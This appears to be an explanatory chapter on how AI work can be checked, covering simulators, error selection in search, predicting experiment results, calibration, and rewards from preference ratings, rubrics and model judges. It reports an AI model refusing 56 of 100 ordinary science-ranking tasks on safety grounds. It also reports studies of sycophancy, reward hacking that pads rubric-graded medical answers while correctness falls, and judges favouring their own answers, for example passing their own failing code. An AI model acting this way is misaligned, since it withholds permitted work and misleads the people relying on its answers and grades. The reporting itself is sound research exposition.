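Scores are much higher on another test, TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes its main result: GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right at an average cost of less than $3 each. Astra could search the literature and write programs for numerical and symbolic calculations. These tools probably helped, as they did for GPT-5, but the two tests contain different problems, so the tools may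 not explain the whole difference in scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 went beyond problems with known answers and solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

None of this work required a laboratory. Some CritPt challenges concern experiments, but Zhu and colleagues point out that these can only involve designing or interpreting an experiment, not running the equipment.

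### When a simulator can replace an experiment

Suppose an engineer wants to know how far a flat steel bar will bend if one end is fixed to a wall and a weight hangs from the other. For a bar of length $L$, width $w$ and thickness $h$, carrying a force $F$, the end drops by

$$d=\frac{4FL^3}{Ewh^3},$$

where $E$ measures the stiffness of the steel. This calculation can replace an experiment if it meets four conditions.

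First, the equations have to be right for the situation. This one works for small bends, but fails if the load is heavy enough to leave the bar permanently bent. The engineer also needs accurate measurements. Because the thickness is cubed, a 5% error in $h$ changes the answer by about 15%.

The third condition is adequate resolution. Most parts have shapes too complicated for a single formula, so a simulator divides them into small cells and calculates the forces between neighbouring cells. If the cells are too large, the simulation can miss a dangerous stress at a sharp corner. Engineers test for this by halving the width of the cells and checking whether the answer changes. In three dimensions, halving the width requires eight times as many cells.

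Finally, someone has to compare the simulator's results with measurements under similar conditions. A simulator that correctly predicts how steel brackets behave at room temperature may be wrong about the same brackets in a furnace. This requirement is the hardest to meet for an AI system that searches for unusual designs, because the more unusual a design is, the less likely anyone is to have measured something similar.

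### How a search selects errors

Even small simulator errors can be a problem if a system tries many designs and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, but the simulator's score for each one is off by a random amount. The winner is then the design with the most favourable error. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's score is too high on average by the following amounts:

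| Number of designs | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

If $\sigma$ is 5%, the best of 1,000 identical designs will seem about 16% better than average.

Real designs do differ. If their true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\tau$, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is, on average,

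$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

On average, 90% of an apparent improvement is real if the true differences among designs are three times as large as the errors in their scores, and 50% is real if they are the same size. As a search narrows to good designs, the true differences tend to shrink while the errors may not, so error makes up a growing share of each apparent improvement. This makes it harder to decide when to stop searching, because the score can keep rising after the designs have stopped getting better.

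A physical test of the winning design will help show whether it won because of an error in the simulator, since the test's own errors have nothing to do with why the design won. Running the same simulator again usually won't show this, because it will make the same error. Google's tests of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in real data centres served the same purpose as a physical test.

As in training, systematic errors can do more damage than random ones. If a simulator leaves out friction, for example, a search may produce a mechanism with dozens of sliding parts that would jam immediately if built.

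### Limits from chaos

Some systems are hard to predict even with the right equations. In a *chaotic* system, small errors in the starting measurements grow roughly exponentially. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and that the forecast becomes useless when the error grows from $e_0$ to $E$. The forecast is then useful for

$$2\log_2\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right)\text{ days}.$$

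If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by $2\log_2 1000$, or about 20 days. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones. Neither more computing power nor a more intelligent forecaster can make up for missing measurements. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, since errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

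Chaos is less of an obstacle when only an average matters. Nobody can predict every eddy behind a wing for long, but the wing's average lift barely depends on any one eddy, so engineers can simulate the lift well enough to compare designs.

### From chips to laboratories

Fields of engineering and science differ in how well they meet these conditions.

| Field | Check before a physical test | Main weakness | Time for a physical test |
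|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Exact tests of the logic; estimates of size, speed and power | Power and speed in the finished chip | Months |
| Structures and airflow | Simulation with well-known equations | Turbulence, wear and fracture | Days to months |
| Robotics | Simulation of moving bodies | Friction, soft materials and faulty sensors | Minutes |
| Laboratory science | Often no adequate simulator | Unknown mechanisms and parameters | Hours to years |

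Chip design has the best check of the four. Digital circuits work with zeros and ones, and engineers design them so that small physical variations don't turn one into the other. A program can therefore predict a circuit's output exactly. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a program can try them all. For 32-bit numbers there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$, which is too many to try, but software can often prove that a new circuit always gives the same result as an existing one. Design tools also estimate the circuit's size, speed and power use from measurements of its standard components.

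*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models improved circuits in Jalapeño, the company's own chip for running AI models, and in AMD hardware. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives further details. Work on Jalapeño began in early 2025 with GPT-4o. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the area of standard components by about 13% in one of the chip's main computing units and 10% in another. Tests on the manufactured chips confirmed the improvements.

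For AMD, the models rewrote the code describing important parts of its flagship graphics processor, which engineers had already optimised heavily. The best result was a 14% improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI says this amounted to about a year's usual progress in less than five months. The figure applies only to particular blocks, although the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, could suggest that it applies to the whole processor. If those blocks took up 30% of the chip and shrank by 14%, the whole chip would shrink by about 4%. The evidence is also less complete than for Jalapeño, because AMD only recently sent some of these designs for manufacture and is saving others for later versions.

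Structural engineers and aircraft designers also have good equations, but can't always solve them accurately. Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, and the number of cells needed to capture all of them grows roughly as

$$\text{Re}^{9/4},$$

where Re is the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the flow and the size of the object. Making a wing ten times larger at the same speed therefore requires about 180 times as many cells. Designers usually replace the smallest eddies with approximate formulas fitted to experiments, and these may not work for a new shape.

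A safety margin can make up for some of this uncertainty. If a bridge must carry 100 tonnes, engineers can design it to hold 150 tonnes in simulation. Even if the simulator overestimates strength by 20%, the bridge will hold 125 tonnes. Chip designers and racing teams have less room for such margins, because they compete over differences of a few per cent in performance.

AI agents can now build engineering simulations themselves. JuliaHub's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Fable 5 for Physical AI, which performs best?* (2026) describes a test on five problems. Each agent worked out the physics, then wrote and ran a model, and a program compared the model's behaviour with that of a hidden reference simulation. Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 0.889 out of 1, and each of its attempts took 16 minutes and cost $9.60. The test is small, and JuliaHub made the agent software. Because the reference is another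 simulation, a high score doesn't show that a model matches a real machine.

Robotics relies heavily on simulation because practice in the real world is slow and breaks equipment. A computer that simulates 4,000 robots at normal speed gives them a combined 11 years of practice in a day. But skills learned in simulation may work less well in reality, a problem known as the *sim-to-real gap*.

Contact between objects is a common cause of simulator errors. A box starts to slide down a ramp when the tangent of the ramp's angle exceeds the coefficient of friction. If a simulator sets this coefficient at 0.5, the simulated box stays put up to 26.6 degrees. If the true value is 0.4, a real box starts to slide at 21.8 degrees, so if a robot learned in the simulator to leave boxes on a 24-degree ramp, real boxes will slide down.

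One remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator changes such values from one practice run to the next. A robot that has practised with coefficients from 0.3 to 0.7 should learn to keep the ramp below 16.7 degrees, which is safe across the whole range but more cautious than necessary on most surfaces. Randomisation doesn't help with something the simulator leaves out, such as metal shavings that build up around a cutting tool.

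Laboratory science often has no good simulator, since scientists may not know which molecules in a cell affect each other, let alone how strongly. The experiment is then the only check. Unlike a simulation, an experiment can benefit from repetition, since averaging four independent measurements halves the random error of one. But experiments take time. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament. At one material a day, that would take more than four years. A hundred laboratories could do the same work in 16 days, but finding out whether patients survive for five years after a treatment would still take at least five years, however many laboratories took part.

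### Stored measurements

Sometimes a new experiment is unnecessary because others have already made enough measurements. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. For decades, biologists worked out these shapes in the laboratory and deposited them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of these shapes to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Even if each had taken only a month to determine, together they would have taken over 14,000 years of work.

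AlphaFold predicts protein shapes using what it learned from known shapes and from patterns in how related proteins have evolved, rather than by simulating the physics of folding. It proved accurate in CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. A biologist can now often use a prediction instead of spending months on an experiment. Predictions are less reliable for proteins without a stable shape, and they don't show whether a drug that fits the protein will be safe.

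Weather forecasting has an even better supply of data. DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 39 years of global weather records, or about 57,000 snapshots at six-hour intervals. These records came partly from simulation, which meteorologists had used to fill in the gaps between weather stations, balloons and satellites. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and in tests it was usually more accurate than the leading conventional simulation. Forecasters can also check their predictions against the actual weather every day.

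Both successes depended on decades of consistently formatted measurements and on new cases resembling old ones. GraphCast still has to start from today's observations, and chaos limits how far ahead it can forecast, however well it is trained. Few other fields have comparable archives. One reader of Understanding AI remarks that the necessary data doesn't exist for most AI systems people might want in future. Language models may be able to forecast the results of some experiments from published research instead of a specialised archive.

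### Simulation and the speed of AI progress

*Bits and Bobs 6/9/25* (2025) argues that the main constraint on runaway AI progress is the need for an accurate simulation of the world. AI should improve quickly wherever computers can simulate the results of its actions, as they can with the parts of a web page. Elsewhere it has to wait for the real world to respond, which is extremely slow compared with training. On this view, better simulators could speed up progress in many fields.

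In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Lee doubts that simulators are enough by themselves, because an accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. A chess program can look many moves ahead because the rules are simple and fully known, but an engineer has to take measurements to find out the rules, or at least the numbers in them.

A discussion below Lee's earlier essay applies this to rockets. One side argues that nobody will ever simulate a launch atom by atom, so any simulation needs simplifying assumptions that only a physical test can check. More computing power would reduce the number of tests but not eliminate them. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specification, so the actual rocket would differ from the simulated one.

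The other side replies that engineers already have data from past tests, and that they build new skyscrapers without first having several prototypes collapse. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on superintelligence, told Lee in an interview that a more intelligent system could choose designs that work despite uncertainty, much as Lego bricks fit together without precise measurement.

The skyscraper example is good evidence against the claim that every new design needs a prototype, but it does little to answer Lee's main argument. Engineers can trust those simulations only because people have spent more than a century testing steel and concrete and investigating collapsed buildings. Bostrom's point is right for bridges, where extra material provides a margin, but less convincing for a drug or an entirely new kind of machine, because choosing a robust design requires some idea of what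 could go wrong.

Lee also expected AI to level off near human ability on many tasks once it had learned what people already know. That hasn't happened in mathematics, where AI has proved theorems that no one had managed to prove, but a proof requires no new measurements.

The two views are largely compatible. Accurate simulators would speed up progress, as *Bits and Bobs* argues, and building them takes data, as Lee argues. The pace depends on how much new data each advance requires. One set of measurements on a new alloy can support simulations of thousands of parts, so the number of experiments doesn't have to grow with the number of designs. If a team has 1,000 candidates and each physical test takes a week, testing them one after another would take about 19 years. If a simulator can reliably narrow them down to ten, the tests take ten weeks. More intelligent designers could perhaps reduce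 ten tests to three. But if the alloy behaves in a way nobody has measured, the simulator may discard the best candidates before anyone tests them.

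## Predicting the result of a test without running it

A language model can predict a test's result from what it learned in training, instead of running a simulator that people have built. If its predictions were reliable enough, they could replace the test, and a system could check its ideas as fast as it could produce them.

Language models can also write simulators. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes a model that predicts what happens next, known as a *world model*, from one that writes a program to calculate it. Anyone can inspect the program for mistakes and rerun it to get the same result, which isn't possible with a direct prediction.

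### What a program will print

This short program adds the squares of the odd numbers from 1 to 5 and prints 35:

```
total = 0
for n in range(1, 6):
    if n % 2 == 1:
        total = total + n * n
print(total)
```

A model can predict the output by working out the value of `total` after each pass through the loop. Ordinary training on code doesn't explicitly teach this, because it shows the text of programs but not what happens when they run. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of models for code, describes a remedy in which developers run many programs, record the contents of memory at each step, and train a model to predict those records.

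Some programs are quicker to run than to predict, but programs that train machine-learning models can take hours. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on the code and results of about 497,000 such programs. From the code and a description of the data, the model predicts what a program will print, including error messages and the final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for a much larger DeepSeek model without this training. The paper did not compare the model with human programmers.

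Ko and colleagues removed exact and near copies of the test programs from the training data, but the test programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training programs, which made prediction easier. A simple rule based on the usual result for each task came within 5% of the true score 55.2% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the trained model. The model predicted every syntax error, which is visible in the code, but did worst on programs that ran out of time.

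### What an experiment will find

BrainBench is an early test of whether models can predict scientific results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues showed models and 171 neuroscientists two versions of a published study's summary, one with an altered result. The models picked the real version 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%.

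To check whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers looked for passages that the models predicted unusually well but that a compression program could not shorten much. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign of memorisation, but the test summaries did not. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier papers were more likely to have appeared online before training ended.

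The wording of a summary could still reveal the answer. The models did much worse when given only the altered passages, so they must have used the rest of the summary too. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, so a high score may not require anything like a scientist's understanding of the brain.

Predicting a result is harder without two versions to choose between. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, many requiring a number or a written answer. Fifteen models scored 14–26%, and experts in the relevant fields scored about 20%. To exclude known results, the researchers turned off web search and used papers published after March 2025, which they say was later than the models' training data.

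Newer models can rank experiments better than chance, but they are far from accurate. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, asked AI agents to rank experiments by outcome, such as the yield of a chemical reaction under different conditions. The agents had up to eight hours and could search the web and run calculations. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 0.478, but it refused 56 of them for safety reasons. GPT-6 Astra ranked all 100 and averaged 0.431. In a typical run, 64% of pairs of experiments were in the right order. The study had no human baseline.

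The agents were not allowed to look up the results or recall them from memory. A search of their records found identifiers of the original studies in 110 of 1,300 runs, but those runs did not score significantly higher. Tu and colleagues also created 16 tasks from unpublished laboratory work, whose results no model could have seen. On these, 12 of the 13 agent set-ups did significantly better than random.

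### Which research idea will work better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two machine-learning methods and asked which would do better on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past comparisons and let it search only papers from before its original training data ended. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each of which included at least one method that appeared after that date.

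On a harder set of 45 pairs, the system scored 64.4% and a majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. Choosing the best expert on each topic in hindsight would have given 60.0%.

Without the special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues consider no better than guessing. But they counted a pair as wrong if the model's choice changed when they swapped the order of the ideas. Tossing a coin for each order would score only 25% under this rule, so GPT-4.1 may have had some ability to predict results even without that training.

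In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 269 ideas for changing machine-learning programs. The researchers produced the results for this study, so no model could have seen them. But the tasks came from old public competitions, so the models may have read about what worked there. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and GPT-6 Astra for 76%. This study had no human baseline either.

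Information about earlier experiments can improve a model's predictions more than longer reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict the effects of changes to how a small language model was trained. The correlation between its ranking of the changes and the real one was 0.61 with low reasoning effort and 0.65 with maximum effort. With low effort and records of 320 earlier experiments, the correlation was 0.89.

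### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right. Calibration can matter more than accuracy when an agent must decide whether to continue without running a test.

Suppose that a test takes one hour and that building on a wrong prediction wastes 20 hours. If a prediction is right with probability $p$, the test is worth running when

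$$20(1-p)>1,\quad\text{or}\quad p<95\%.$$

Suppose a test takes one hour and building on a wrong prediction wastes 20 hours. A model that is right 80% of the time but always gives 99% confidence will never run the test, so it will waste an average of four hours per prediction. A calibrated model can lose less time even if it is right only 75% of the time, with 98% confidence in half its predictions and 52% in the rest. It will build on the confident predictions, wasting an average of 0.4 hours on each, and spend an hour testing each of the others, for an overall average of 0.7 hours per prediction.

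Besides being calibrated, a model's confidence needs to be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. A model that was right 75% of the time and claimed 75% confidence every time would be calibrated, but it would still have to test every prediction.

Sehwag and colleagues found that human experts were much better than models at judging which experimental results they could predict. They asked both to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. Models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. However, the models' accuracy rose with the experts' ratings, so an expert could have helped to identify which of the models' predictions to trust.

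The agents that Tu and colleagues tested were also overconfident. In 63 reports where an agent predicted its own score, the median prediction was 0.61 and the median result was 0.49. The predictions had almost no relationship to the results.

Confidence was more informative in two other studies. On BrainBench, models were more often right when they were more confident, and Ko and colleagues found the same for program output. Both studies calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to different texts, rather than asking the model how confident it was. This may explain why confidence was more informative, but the tasks also differed.

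Training can improve calibration if it rewards honest probabilities. One way is to give the model a penalty of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to a claim and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a claim with an 80% chance of being true, saying 80% gives an average penalty of 0.16, the lowest possible, while saying 100% gives 0.20. Scoring rules that always favour the true probability are called *strictly proper*. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Hinks, 2026) found that training with such rules improved calibration on biology problems and also made models better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

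### Chains of predictions

Errors build up when each prediction depends on the one before. If each of ten steps is predicted correctly with independent probability 0.95, the whole chain is right with probability

$$0.95^{10}\approx0.60.$$

Occasional real tests can prevent an early mistake from spoiling all the later work. Suppose that each step takes an hour and that a test shows whether everything since the last test is right. If not, the agent repeats that work with the same chance of success. With a test of $c$ hours after every $m$ steps, the average time to complete ten steps is

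$$\frac{10}{m}\times\frac{m+c}{0.95^m}.$$

| Steps between tests | Hours with a 6-minute test | Hours with a 1-hour test | Hours with a 5-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 | 21.1 | 63.2 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 38.8 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 15.5 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 25.1 |

A very quick test is worth running after every step or two, a one-hour test halfway through and at the end, and a five-hour test only at the end. If the errors share a cause, the whole chain will be right more often than the formula implies, but repeating the work is less likely to correct a mistake.

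An agent can also use its confidence to decide when to run a test. Ko and colleagues' agent ran a program when the model's confidence in its prediction was low, and otherwise usually relied on the prediction. This reduced the time spent running programs by 30–40%, with no clear loss in the quality of the final solutions.

### Ranking experiments and certifying results

A forecast too unreliable to settle a question can still help researchers choose which experiments to run first. Suppose the predicted and actual gains from a set of ideas follow normal distributions and have a correlation of $\rho$. Bansal and colleagues point out that the idea with the highest prediction will achieve, on average, a share $\rho$ of the best idea's lead over the average idea. For Opus 5.5, $\rho^2$ was 0.49, so $\rho$ was 0.7. The best of 100 ideas is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so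 the model's first choice would be about 1.75 above.

The same forecast is much less reliable for judging whether a particular idea will work. Under these assumptions, the actual gain varies around the best forecast with a standard deviation $\sqrt{1-0.49}$, or about 0.71, times the original. If the average idea has no effect, an idea with a forecast gain of half the original standard deviation still has about a 24% chance of making the program worse, so someone who needs to know that it is an improvement has to run it.

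Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models they tested underestimate large changes. When a change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. But even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would do this, because it couldn't know which ideas would turn out to be exceptional. Comparing the average actual change with a given prediction is a better test of calibration. Their figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too large.

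Rankings have already improved automated research. Wang and colleagues had a model choose three experiments out of 16. When the model was given records from the same research setting, the gain it lost by missing the best experiment fell by an average of 58%. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), Foster, Al Omari and colleagues used predictions to choose which programs an agent should run. This raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, and adding small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. Models are also getting better at predicting scores, according to *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well they choose experiments.

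### Predictions about new solutions

Models learn from past results, so their predictions may be least reliable for new solutions, which are often the ones that most need testing. The evidence supports this objection for some meanings of "new" but not others.

Results do not seem to be consistently harder to predict just because they are unpublished. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.42 on published work and 0.41 on unpublished work. Astra at medium effort scored lower on unpublished work (0.30, against 0.43 on published work), but Qwen3.8 scored higher (0.39, against 0.23). Wen and colleagues' system was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished research ideas. That was about the same as its accuracy on the harder set of published ideas, but well below its 77% on the full test.

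In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. Accuracy was similar for advances before and after the models' training data ended. This is weak evidence against the objection because the models were close to chance in both cases. On 100 advances in AI, people scored 73.0% and GPT-4o scored 52.5% with the same evidence. Many of the events had already happened when the people took part, so some may have remembered the outcomes, although they were told to skip any events they recognised.

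Unfamiliar kinds of task are a bigger problem. When Ko and colleagues left three tasks out of training, their model was 53.3% accurate on programs for those tasks, compared with 77.9% on familiar tasks. Two general models did about as well on the three tasks as on the others, so the drop was probably due to unfamiliarity rather than difficulty.

Tu and colleagues found that agents also rely too much on simple trends. When experiments differed in a quantity such as temperature, a quarter of the agents' rankings rose or fell almost perfectly with that quantity, compared with 11% of the actual rankings. The researchers had avoided many simple trends, which partly explains the difference. But an agent that expects a trend to continue will misjudge a new material that doesn't follow it.

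Familiar materials can be hard to predict too. The agents ranked a set of battery liquids almost perfectly by electrical conductivity, scoring 0.89–0.95, but scored between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking liquids from the same series by the range of voltages each could withstand.

Reasoning about a new situation sometimes works better than relying on the closest past results. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, variants of a training method called Muon had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple program that averaged similar cases predicted an improvement of 0.018. But the new setting already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5 predicted that it would be worse by 0.035, without seeing any of the past results.

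The objection is therefore stronger for unfamiliar kinds of problem than for new results in a familiar field. An agent could allow for this if it were less confident on unfamiliar problems, but Ko and colleagues showed that confidence tracked accuracy only on familiar tasks. As another safeguard, their agent always runs a program whose predicted score would be a new best, however confident it is in the prediction.

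## Work for which no reliable check exists

An agent that doubts its forecast of a program's score can run the program. For much other work there is no such test, or none that gives an answer in time. There are four main reasons:

- **The result comes years later.** A government that raises the minimum age for buying tobacco hopes to prevent lung cancer, which usually develops decades after a person starts smoking.
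- **Testing costs too much.** A late-stage drug trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a company can test only a few of the thousands of molecules a model might propose.
- **Experts disagree on what counts as good.** A logician can check whether an argument against eating meat follows from its premises, but philosophers will still disagree about the premises.
- **The checker can't understand the work.** A 3,000-page report on the safety of a nuclear reactor may combine metallurgy, fluid dynamics and software, and no single reader may know enough to tell whether the chapters fit together.

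It eventually becomes clear whether a tobacco law or a drug worked, so researchers can test a substitute check on past cases with known outcomes. No later event will settle whether eating meat is wrong, so on that question researchers can only find out whether a substitute agrees with the judgments of particular people.

### Preference ratings

The oldest substitute in wide use is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. Developers then train a *reward model* to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

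$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, for example, A's score should be one point higher than B's. The score then serves as the reward in training, in place of an answer key or a test suite.

Such a reward measures what raters like. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in two studies rated answers that flattered them or took their side about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say the system they chose had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

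Preference data don't always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of ratings and found that preferred answers were, on average, only somewhat more validating than the alternatives. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Ratings are probably most misleading when the rater can't tell whether an answer is right and has to judge it mostly by how it is presented.

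Citations are a slower kind of rating, given by a whole research field. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, rewarding them for picking the more-cited paper. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters improved its accuracy at this task from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6%. It did equally well on papers published after those in its training data.

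Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge, trained the same way, to train another model to propose research ideas. The model proposed several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. In 81.5% of comparisons, a majority of three other AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's. With a judge that had not learned from citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the citation data. Nobody carried out the ideas, and a judge that predicts citations may favour fashionable topics over important ones.

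### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. A *model judge*, which is a language model used to grade outputs, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

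$$\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also had the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score, which worked better. The table shows results for this overall-score method and for simpler ones on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading rubrics written by doctors.

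| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric added 12 points over plain scoring, but a reference answer alone added 7.8. Much of the benefit therefore came from information the solver didn't have, as with an answer key. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it can miss the same faults as the training reward. In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, rubrics beat plain scoring by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key.

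Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model on medical questions, using a reliable judge to apply the rubrics, then had three stronger models compare its answers with those from before training. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and concision by 2.91.

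About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Listing everything an answer should leave out is much harder, so a model can gain points by adding material even if some of it is wrong.

A less reliable judge caused further errors. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge medical answers during training, and they counted the criteria it newly marked as met over each short stretch. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these verdicts at first and 65% later.

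*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to adding up points across criteria. An answer that missed the most important advice could make up the points with easy additions, such as a reminder to drink water. Training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which doctors had written to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

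The researchers then sorted the criteria into a few groups, gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, and cancelled the credit if the answer made certain serious mistakes. This raised the HealthBench score to 35.0 and the score on the doctors' separate criteria to 36.8, but the second score was still far below the untrained model's.

The results differed greatly between fields. Two model judges, working without a rubric, compared answers from the untrained model with those from the model trained on summed criteria. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

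| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The results were most encouraging for writing, where both judges almost always preferred the trained model. Its score on a writing benchmark rose from 49.2 to 64.6, or to 67.1 with grouped criteria. Human readers might still disagree, since two models can favor the same kind of prose. In science, the two judges gave nearly opposite verdicts, so whether the training looked successful would depend on which judge was used.

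Developers can directly check any parts of a task that have exact answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining exact checks for some problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

### Model judges and their own answers

A model judge costs far less than an expert and can grade thousands of answers an hour. Its score is an estimate of an answer's quality, and depends partly on whether the answer resembles what the model would have written.

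In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. Models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B.

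This comparison avoids treating a justified preference as bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also rated its answers highest, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Removing the rubric made little difference. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so the judges were probably responding to style or content. An answer twice as long also ranked 1.31 places better. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so these results show how the judges differ but not which of them is right.

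In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied how models judge solutions to programming problems, where tests show which verdicts are correct. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the code was its own rather than from another model family. This was partly because GPT-5's mistakes were harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups of problems matched for difficulty. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11, although two Llama models showed no such bias. Using a panel of models from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

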